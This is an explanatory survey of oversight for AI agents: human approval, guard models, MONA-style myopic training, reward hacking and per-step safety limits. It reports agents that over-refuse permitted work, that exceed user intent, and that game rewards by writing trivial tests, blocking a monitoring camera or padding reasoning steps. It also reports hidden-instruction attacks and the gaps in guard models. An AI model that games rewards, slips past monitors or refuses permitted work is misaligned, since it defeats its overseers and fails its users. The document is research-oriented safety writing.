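Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor results. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so they missed most of them even when fresh. They may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment, with no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts its users less. But auto mode caught so many more dangerous commands than the testers that these reservations probably don't change which did better. Simon Willison, a programmer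 who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presented. They may often have wanted a different approach rather than seen a danger, but the high rate still suggests that people give more thought to one large proposal than to the hundredth small one. People can also miss problems when they review a plan. In the disk example, the 30-day rule looks reasonable until somebody opens the wrong file.

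### Better information for reviewers

People also approve bad actions because the request contains too little information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues showed 80 volunteers four kinds of approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set at the start of the task.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
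|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People did better with more information, but took more than twice as long to decide. The difference between the last two screens is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate, after adjusting for the mix of people and tasks, that stating the combined effect lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

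Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, although half of all requests were harmful. At work, harmful requests might be one in a thousand, so reviewers have far less reason to stay alert. But the volunteers had no experience with the projects they were judging, and users might spot problems more easily in their own files.

### Asking only about risky actions

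Magentic-UI is an experimental Microsoft system designed to save people's attention for the actions that need it. Its action guard screens each action before the agent carries it out (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Developers label every type of action in advance.

| Developer's label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The agent goes ahead |
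| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user has to approve it |

The middle category is needed because a click can open a menu or pay for an order. Labels like these suit small actions with a limited range of effects. A script could belong to any of the three categories, depending on what it contains. Magentic-UI runs the agent's code in an isolated container to limit any damage.

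The user can also edit the agent's plan and must accept it before the agent starts. In a study with 12 people, many edited the plan to add their own preferences. Half thought the agent didn't need permission to put items in a shopping cart, although two preferred that it ask more often than strictly necessary. Four wanted a third choice besides approving or rejecting an action, which some commercial systems offer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where developers can have a person change an action's details before it runs.

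Mozannar and colleagues also tested how much occasional help improves the agent's work, with a second language model playing the user. On 162 research questions, the agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each question. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user also supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave none, so the improvement didn't come only from the agent asking for help at the right times.

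To test safety, the team tried 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None succeeded under the default settings. The agent also ran in a container with a separate browser, so this result doesn't show how much the action guard contributed.

### Guard models that check each call

A guard model doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes, and developers have to choose its error rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage guard. A quick filter allows or flags an action, and the guard reviews flagged actions again with written reasoning. The guard skips actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and ordinary edits inside the user's project.

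On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful calls that the guard missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to, for instance by treating a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

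Step size affects how often the guard blocks harmless actions and how often it misses harmful ones. With a 0.4% false alarm rate, the guard would wrongly block about four of a thousand harmless deletions if the agent requested them one by one. If the agent put them all in one script, the guard would make only one decision. Small steps also give the guard more chances to catch a harmful plan. If it had an independent 17% chance of missing each harmful call, it would miss three in a row only about 0.5% of the time. But if the guard misclassifies the first call because of an error about what the user permitted, it will probably misclassify the other two for the same reason.

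*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether guard models can judge single tool calls before they run. Each example contains the user's request, the agent's history and the next call. In one part of the test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, flagged all 352 unsafe calls, but its overall accuracy was only 55.7%, which means it also flagged about 62% of the 868 safe ones. A smaller model that Mou and colleagues trained for this task caught 89.5% of the unsafe calls and wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones.

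They also compared two responses to an unsafe call: ending the whole task, or explaining the problem to the agent and letting it choose a different action. The table gives results for a GPT-4o agent that encountered hidden malicious instructions while working.

| Response to an unsafe call | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
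| Explain and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Explaining the problem to the agent was almost as safe as ending the task, and the agent completed twice as many tasks. In another test, giving the agent a safety rating without the explanation raised the attack success rate from 7% to 26%. Small steps make these corrections more useful, because the agent can replace one bad call and keep the rest of its work. If the guard blocks a long script, the agent has to work out which part caused the block.

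### Safe agents that refuse permitted work

An agent can look safe because it refuses anything suspicious. Yang and colleagues tested for this by pairing each permitted task that looked risky with a similar forbidden one that looked routine. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
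| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The "uncensored" version of Qwen, which refuses less, completed more than twice as many permitted tasks as the ordinary version, so the ordinary version can't have failed mainly because the tasks were too hard. Difficulty may still explain some other agents' failures. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many permitted tasks, which shows that the trade-off between safety and usefulness isn't fixed.

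These results cover the agents' own decisions, but a separate guard also has to distinguish permitted actions from prohibited ones. If it blocks too much permitted work, users may switch it off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

### Harm that appears only in the sequence

A harmful plan can consist entirely of steps that look acceptable, as in the earlier example of the leaked secret key. In the main example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent is misled by instructions in a document, copies the full invoices into a report, and later asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file's name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows both the original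 restriction and where the report's contents came from can tell that the agent shouldn't send it.

A guard that checks every step can catch such plans if it also keeps a record of the whole task. Hossain and colleagues built one that tracks which files the agent used to create each new file. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its record of earlier steps, it caught only 16. When they used it to block actions, one agent did something forbidden in six of 120 attacked runs, down from 52. The agent still completed 100 of 120 ordinary tasks, down from 104.

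A reviewer also has to catch errors early enough to stop the harm. Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, and noted that many others can't be prevented that late. In Pong, a player often loses a point because of an error made hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the loss is obvious, no move can prevent it. A reviewer who looks only for immediate danger would approve every step up to that point.

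Checking the finished task gives the reviewer the most evidence, but by then the agent may already have done something like send invoices. Reviewing at the end works well only if the software can hold changes back until the review, as Cordon does with files and messages. Anthropic uses a compromise when Claude Code hands work to another agent. The guard checks the assignment before the other agent starts, while it can still compare the assignment with the user's request. It then checks everything the other agent did before the results go back. If the second check finds a problem, the guard adds a warning to the results, but any harm has already happened.

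All of these checks depend on good records. When some events were missing from the record, Hossain and colleagues' guard caught 51 of the 80 violations instead of 69. When the guard also blocked every action it couldn't assess, the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks fell to 76.7%. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Guards may therefore have less of an agent's reasoning to examine in future.

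## Reward hacking within one step and across several

Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so it can teach an agent to do things that reviewers and guard models would want to stop. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their developers, including some that bypassed human oversight, and argues that today's large models can make such problems worse. Step size affects which hacks training can discover and whether a short-sighted training method can prevent them.

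### One action or several

In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. For example, a chatbot may agree with a user's mistaken belief because people give higher ratings to answers they agree with. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps.

Suppose developers train the agent with the full disk to work in two steps. It first lists the files that somebody might still need, and a grader awards 0.1 points if every file on the list matters. The agent then deletes files and earns 1 point if it frees 20 GB and keeps all the listed files. If the list includes last year's accounts, which are in the log folder, the agent can't free quite enough space from that folder and has to find the rest elsewhere. Suppose it manages this 60% of the time. If it leaves the accounts off the list,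 it can delete the whole folder and always earn the 1 point.

| First step | Reward for the list | Expected reward for the deletions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| List without the accounts | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

An agent that learns from the total reward will leave out the accounts, but one that chooses its list only for the list's own reward has no reason to, because both lists earn 0.1.

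Now suppose the agent writes one script that makes the list and deletes the files. It takes one action and receives one reward, which averages 0.7 or 1.1, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead learns the hack. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to. By this definition, the same hack took two steps before and takes one now. More generally, if designers merge a whole task into a single step, an agent that maximizes its next reward is maximizing

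r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n

which is what a far-sighted agent without discounting would maximize anyway.

One advantage of merging is that the grader sees the incomplete list and the deletions together. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that several steps are harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, because the agent can react to what happens in between. But they also consider very long or powerful single steps very hard to evaluate.

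### Training one step ahead

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action at step i to increase

r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + …

MONA adjusts it to increase only

r_i^I + r_i^A

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or another model. A MONA agent can still work toward a distant goal, but it learns to do so through steps the overseer expects to be useful.

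Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram to show why this removes the incentive to prepare later hacks. Arrows in the diagram run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to every later reward. In MONA, later rewards don't count, so the paths stop at the action's immediate result. In the disk example, the list still affects the final check, but passing the check no longer reinforces the choice of list.

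The agent still has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and approval. For example, it might describe a bad list so persuasively that the overseer approves of it. MONA does nothing to prevent this kind of single-step hack.

### Why approval must not wait for results

An overseer could judge the list more accurately after seeing how the clean-up turned out. But the incomplete list leads to a perfect final score, so an overseer who relied on that score would give it more approval than the complete one. That approval would restore the incentive that MONA had removed.

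Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | The overseer has to know how to finish |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | The overseer can misjudge it |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
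| Finishes the task and looks at the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The incentives are nearly those of ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | The method becomes ordinary training |

The MONA researchers expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases. In their experiment with loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to pass forbidden information from one step to the next in disguise. Training with MONA did not, but the behavior returned when approval depended on how a frozen model completed the task.

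### Tests that are too easy

Their coding experiment closely resembles the disk example. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass those tests. Another model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests the program passed, and this score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

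Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent ten times with each method, using different random seeds but the same rewards. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so a trivial program could pass them. Agents trained this way earned more training reward than the MONA agents, but the MONA agents did much better on a separate set of thorough tests that the agents had not written. Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

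The comparison is convincing because the rewards were identical, so a better grader can't explain MONA's advantage. However, the set-up was somewhat artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution. They think this subtly affected what the agent explored.

The MONA agents also had little reason to write thorough tests, because the grader ignored coverage. If difficult tests had contained mistakes more often, easy tests would have earned a higher immediate reward, and MONA could have taught the agent to write easy tests too. A single-step hack was also possible in the second step, where the program could recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers without solving the problem.

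Far-sighted training doesn't always produce a hack, even when one is available. In another experiment, which Farquhar and colleagues call inconclusive, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have earned more by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their spending limits in their opening bids, but under both training methods they ended up bidding up to their limits.

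### A longer horizon and a blocked camera

Two steps are too few to show what happens as an agent looks further ahead, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and collect two rewards.

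Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. The second box offsets the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so the hack scores higher whenever the agent has time to finish it. For example, an honest solution that took 8 steps would score 0.92, and a hack that took 20 would score 1.80.

Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent approval based on how well an honest policy would do from each position. They varied the agent's optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards training counts. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step ahead pushed a single box into the hole. As the horizon grew, the agent learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for the hack,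 though a designer who can't recognize the hack would have trouble finding those horizons.

The researchers also tested neural networks in this world. Heath (2026) analyzed their published data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and found that ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behavior in 7.7%. Training with MONA and accurate approval led to hacking in 0% and the intended behavior in 99.9%.

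Heath then replaced the accurate approval with an estimate that simple programs had learned from examples of intended and hacked behavior. The best version never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. This may be weak evidence about learned approval, because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails has few opportunities to hack, so longer training could improve its performance, bring back the hack, or both.

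### How large a step should be

Since MONA can't prevent hacks within a step, Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than a step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. This may allow long steps for a weak agent. For an agent with far more than human abilities, they warn that steps could have to be very short and that designers might not know how short.

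These two limits can differ widely. A reviewer may be able to judge a 50-line script that only reads files, while a single line can delete a database. Farquhar and colleagues mention one turn of dialogue or one web request as a natural step. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was a single web request, so even a natural step can be too large.

Larger steps and longer horizons have similar effects. An agent that optimizes one step of 50 operations can learn a hack that needs all 50, and so can an agent that optimizes 50 steps of one operation each. A designer who trains a coding agent one tool call at a time may think its horizon is short, but a single call can contain a script with a thousand operations.

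Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. In M-step myopia, training counts rewards for M steps and then relies on approval. Rewards beyond that point have no direct influence, whereas a discount factor reduces their influence gradually. But they can still affect training indirectly, because they shape the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards within the horizon.

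A shorter horizon usually makes multi-step hacking less likely, but Farquhar and colleagues could not prove this in general. If the first part of a hack earns a good reward by itself, a short-sighted agent may learn it by accident and then discover the rest. They also construct a small task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks best over two steps ends badly.

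### The case against short-sighted training

MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move turned out to be brilliant, but David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that Go players thought the person placing the stones might have made a mistake. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move.

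In Go, the reward is winning, so a surprising strategy that wins is a good one. When designers can't specify the reward as exactly, a surprising strategy may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would rather improve monitoring. They developed it for future agents whose hacks people may be unable to detect.

Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. One concern is that an agent may learn to plan ahead even though it is trained on only one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this can happen. MONA removes one reason training might produce multi-step hacks, but a model that has acquired goals in some other way may still pursue them over many steps.

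A more mathematical objection is that approval can create the same incentives as a long-term reward. Let M(s, a) be any approval function, and define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. A far-sighted agent values an action at its reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. If M gives the value of the next action, the last two terms cancel and leave M(s, a). A far-sighted agent trained on R therefore prefers exactly the same actions as a short-sighted agent trained on M. So a short horizon doesn't rule out any behavior by itself, and everything depends on what the overseer approves.

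This is correct, but few designers would write such a reward by hand. They are more likely to start with a simple one, such as a point for freeing 20 GB. If that reward is wrong in even one situation, a far-sighted agent can learn a long series of actions that leads there. If an overseer misjudges one action, a short-sighted agent learns that action but has no reason to steer toward situations where the mistake will happen again. This difference shrinks if the overseer makes the same mistake at every step. For example, an overseer who wrongly believes that only recent files matter would approve both the incomplete list and the deletions that follow.

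Judging actions before their results are known is also hard. If an agent reorganizes a company's files, it may take a week to learn whether employees can still find what they need. Ordinary training can wait for that information, but a MONA overseer has to predict it. Farquhar and colleagues partly address this by proving that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do from the next state onward, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. MONA can therefore improve on imitation, but the proof assumes the overseer knows how well the expert would do.

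### Finer actions are not more frequent actions

An earlier experiment seems to show that agents hack more when they make decisions more often. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed "proxy" rewards and compared the results with the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In one task, the agent controls a car merging onto a busy highway. The true reward favors short journeys, but the proxy favors a high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped car stuck.

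Pan and colleagues also tested what they call action space resolution by rounding a car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε. With finer rounding, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. They introduce the idea with a car that might correct its course every millisecond instead of every second, but the experiment did not vary how often the car acted.

Suppose the car can accelerate by anything from −3 to 3 meters per second squared. With ε = 1 it has seven settings, and with ε = 0.1 it has 61. It chooses equally often in both cases, so the result is evidence that greater precision can make reward hacking worse, at least in this traffic simulation with one size of network. The result doesn't show how more frequent decisions would affect reward hacking.

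More frequent decisions might well have a similar effect, because an agent that can act every millisecond can do everything a slower agent can, and more. But very short steps make learning harder, as the experiments with frame skipping showed, so the agent might discover fewer hacks. Nguyen and colleagues varied how often their Street Fighter agents made decisions and saw repetitive tactics, which look like hacking if the designers wanted a good general player. But the study measured wins, not a separate true reward. A clearer test would keep the precision fixed, vary the decision interval, and report both the proxy and the true reward.

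### Rewards for tokens and reasoning steps

Developers can train a language model by rewarding each token, each reasoning step, each turn or only the finished task, and the choice affects what training reinforces. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that a reward for the whole task is a step-level reward with one very large step.

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested units of different lengths in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's answers. The language model still wrote one token at a time, but training treated each group of n tokens as one macro-action, which made it easier to work out which parts of an answer had earned the reward. On a summarization task, the grouped method reached the same scores as ordinary training 1.7 to 2 times faster. The smallest model's final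 score was 1.41, compared with 0.84 under ordinary training.

The reward model gave its highest scores when the whole summary counted as one action, but GPT-4, acting as a separate judge, preferred the summaries from training with groups of five tokens. This is weak evidence that larger units make the reward model easier to exploit, because the GPT-4 comparisons used only 50 examples and, for the smallest model, GPT-4's judgments matched human judgments just 58% of the time. Chai and colleagues were measuring performance and did not test for hacking.

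Two studies of mathematical and other reasoning used process reward models, which score each step of an answer, and observed reward hacking. In both, the model exploited the division into steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that when training added up the scores of later steps, the model produced more "thinking" steps and fewer attempts at a solution. When the researchers changed how they compared steps with the average, longer answers received a larger penalty, and the model learned to write a single very long step.

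*ScalePRM* (2025) reports the same two extremes. When 40% of the reward came from the average score of the steps and 60% from the verdict on the answer, the model wrote more and more steps. When the researchers divided the step reward by the number of steps, the model put everything into one step. Rewarding only the final outcome also failed without rules about the answer's format, because the model earned reward by appending solutions.

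In an invented example of how these rules go wrong, an answer has three good steps that score 0.9 each and one serious error that scores 0.1. The model could add six trivial steps that score 1.0 each, or combine the original four into one step that the grader scores 0.5.

| Answer | Sum of scores | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four steps | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| With six trivial steps added | 8.8 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
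| Everything in one step | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Padding raises the sum and the average of the step scores. *Stop Summation* recommends judging an answer by its lowest-scoring step, so that padding gains nothing. In this example, however, merging the steps raises the lowest score from 0.1 to 0.5 because the error is scored together with better work. The researchers also had to check final answers against known solutions to prevent some hacks.

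The model could exploit these rewards because it controlled where its steps ended. Developers can avoid this by setting the boundaries themselves, but *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that it is often unclear what should count as a step. A language-model agent has similar control over how it divides its work into tool calls.

### Rewards for turns and whole tasks

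A reward for each tool call can directly influence the agent's choice to make that call. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent 1 point for success and −1 for failure, plus 0.1 points for each valid turn with a tool call, up to 1 point. The researchers added this limit to stop the agent from repeating pointless calls. The table shows the total reward if both parts count fully, leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting.

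| Result | One call | Ten calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Failure | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The agent earns more by dividing its work into more calls, up to a limit of ten. It earns 1.1 points if it clears the disk with one script and 2 if it uses ten smaller ones. Smaller calls might make the agent easier to review, but it would earn the same reward if nine of the ten calls did nothing useful.

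*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with one reward for the finished video and another for good work in each turn, such as inspecting the footage. After 30 training updates, the turn-level reward kept rising while the reward for the finished video fell. The agent continued to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final video.

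The researchers prevented this by reducing the weight of the turn-level reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three types of task, the agent then scored an average of 0.568, compared with 0.559 for an agent rewarded only for the result, so the turn-level reward gave little benefit even without the hacking. The hacking also differs from the problem MONA addresses, because each inspection was useful and the harm came from doing too many of them.

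Some developers conclude that it is safer to reward only the finished task. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives an agent 1 point for completing a task correctly and nothing otherwise, and argues that this prevents it from exploiting rewards for format or correct tool syntax. The argument is sound for those hacks, but it isn't backed by a measurement, and it assumes the final check is reliable. A single reward at the end also gives the agent a reason to prepare hacks in earlier steps, as in the coding experiment.

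When a language model checks an agent's final answers, the agent can learn to exploit it. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains an agent that works through long documents and takes notes, and it credits every action according to the result of the whole attempt. In early experiments, the researchers often saw the agent exploit the judge. They began screening answers for hedging, ambiguity and excessive length, and used a different judge for the final evaluation. They don't say whether rewarding smaller units would have reduced the hacking.

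Spreading the reward over a conversation doesn't prevent reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compared training on single replies with training on whole conversations, where the reward was the average score of the replies. The model exploited the reward model in both cases and used some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. These are single-step hacks repeated in every turn, so it makes sense that training on whole conversations didn't remove them.

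Other comparisons measure performance rather than reward hacking, and an agent can learn efficiently from a reward while still exploiting it. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) compares turn-level rewards with five alternatives, ranging from one reward for the whole conversation to feedback on every token. It warns that token-level feedback can be noisy and lead to overfitting.

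*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves hacks that consist of several intermediate actions to future work. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that most evaluations still focus on whether the agent completes the whole task. If the reward and the evaluation rely on the same flawed check, an agent that has learned to exploit it will also score well in the evaluation.

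## Limits that are set per step

Designers also restrain agents with fixed numbers, such as a discount factor, a maximum chance of failure, or a limit on how far the agent may depart from trusted behavior. Many of these numbers apply to each step. If designers change the length of a step but not the number, they may unintentionally make the limit much stricter or looser.

### Discount factors

With γ = 0.99, an agent's horizon of about 100 steps lasts 100 seconds if each step takes one second, but only 10 seconds if each takes a tenth of a second. To keep the same horizon in time, designers have to raise γ to the power of the new step length:

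0.99^0.1 ≈ 0.999

The agent then looks about 1,000 steps ahead, which is again 100 seconds.

This matters for safety because harm often comes well after the action that causes it. Suppose an action leads to a loss of 100 points 50 seconds later. With one-second steps, the agent counts this loss as 100 × 0.99^50, or about 61 points. With steps of a tenth of a second and the same γ, it counts the loss as 100 × 0.99^500, which is less than one point, so an immediate gain of one point would outweigh it.

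Even with the right γ, discrete steps don't match continuous time exactly. De Asis and Sutton point out that the standard formula gives the first reward its full weight, although the agent receives it only at the end of the step. With a discount factor of 0.25 per second, a reward that arrives steadily at 1 per second during a one-second step is worth about 0.54 in continuous time. The standard formula gives 1. De Asis and Sutton's correction, which starts discounting one step earlier, gives 0.25, which is somewhat closer.

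If all steps are equally long, the correction multiplies every total by the same factor and doesn't change which policy is best. The correction matters when step lengths vary, as they did in an experiment with a simulated motor. In that experiment, the corrected version never did worse than the uncorrected one once both were properly tuned, and it helped more at longer intervals. The correction also gives an action less credit or blame for what happens during an accidental delay. This seems reasonable for ordinary rewards, but designers may not want a serious harm to count for less because a connection failed.

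### Chances of failure

If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is

1 − (1 − p)^T

A limit of 0.1% on the chance of failure at each step allows a 63% chance of failure over 1,000 steps. Merging the steps into groups of ten leaves only 100 chances to fail, but whether this lowers the total risk depends on how risky each merged step is.

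| Steps in the task | Risk per step | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 basic steps | 0.1% | 63% |
| 100 merged steps that combine the same basic steps | 1.0% | 63% |
| 100 merged steps, each held to 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 shorter steps, each allowed 0.1% | 0.1% | More than 99.99% |

Designers who claim the 9.5% have to show that ten operations together fail no more often than one did before. If failures are independent, about 3,000 merged steps without a failure would support this with 95% confidence. Merging doesn't save any testing, because those steps contain 30,000 basic operations, the same number needed to show that a basic step fails at most 0.01% of the time.

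Failures often share a cause, such as a wrong rule in a script. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% risk of failure, the total risk is 0.1% when all the steps fail together or not at all, and 100% in the worst case, where no two failures coincide. The same limit per step can therefore allow very different total risks, so designers who care about the whole task should set a limit for it and derive the limit for each step from that. A 1% limit for a task of 1,000 independent steps allows a risk of only about 0.001% per step.

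### Cost budgets

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes its reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost within a budget. Suppose a robot's cost is 1 for every step it spends within half a meter of a person, and its budget is 20. At ten steps per second, it may spend two seconds that close. At one step per second, the same budget allows 20 seconds, and at 100 steps per second it allows only 0.2 seconds.

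Designers can fix this by measuring cost per second instead of per step. Park and colleagues multiply the reward per second by the step length, and the same can be done with a cost. The robot's limit is then two seconds at any step length. But this conversion would be wrong for single events such as collisions. A collision is equally serious however short the step is, and multiplying its cost by 0.01 would make the limit almost ignore it.

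Long steps can also cause penalties to be missed. De Asis and Sutton note that robotics environments often compute rewards from the state at the end of a step. If a penalty is computed the same way, a robot that passes a person in the middle of a two-second step may receive none. If the robot passed people at random times, the average penalty over many passes would still be correct, but a learning agent could discover how to time its passes to avoid the penalty every time.

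### Obeying a stop order

El Mhamdi and colleagues also define θ, the probability that an agent obeys an interruption, per step. Safely interruptible agents raise θ toward 1 as they learn. Suppose θ = 0.9 and somebody holds the stop button down for ten seconds.

| | One step per second | Ten steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time the agent acts as usual | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it obeys throughout | 35% | 0.003% |
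| Chance that it ignores the button for all of a given second | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

The right way to adjust θ for shorter steps depends on what a lapse can do. If a single action can delete something, designers should raise θ to 0.9^0.1, or about 0.99, to keep the chance of full obedience at 35%. If harm takes a full second of continuous movement, shorter steps are already much safer with the same θ.

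Shorter steps also make θ rise sooner under the schedule 1 − 1/√n, where n counts visits to a state. After 100 seconds in a state, an agent that takes ten steps per second obeys 97% of the time, compared with 90% at one step per second. El Mhamdi and colleagues' version for m agents is slower because it uses the m-th root instead of the square root. With four agents, θ takes 10,000 visits to reach 90%.

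### Divergence from a trusted policy

Developers often limit how far training may move a language model from an earlier version whose behavior they know. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the new policy and β the trusted one, it is the average of log(π(a)/β(a)) over the actions that π takes, in units called nats. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

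total divergence = expected sum of the divergences at each step

A limit of κ per step therefore allows up to Tκ over T steps. If κ is 0.01 nats per token, the total over 1,000 tokens can reach 10 nats. An agent needs log(1/p) nats to make certain an event that has probability p under the trusted policy, so 10 nats are enough to guarantee something the trusted policy would do once in about 22,000 attempts. A strict limit at every token stops the agent from using all 10 nats at once, but many small shifts can still add up to that total.

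The same accumulation affects training, where a model learns from text that a slightly different version of it wrote. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a response of 4,096 tokens in which the two versions diverge by at most 0.0001 nats per token. The total divergence is at most 0.41 nats, but the classical bound on the error in the estimated improvement grows with the square of the length and comes to 1,677, although the highest possible reward is 1. Even their tightest bound for this example, which assumes more about the two versions, is 4.1. They propose discarding a whole response if any token in it exceeds the divergence limit.

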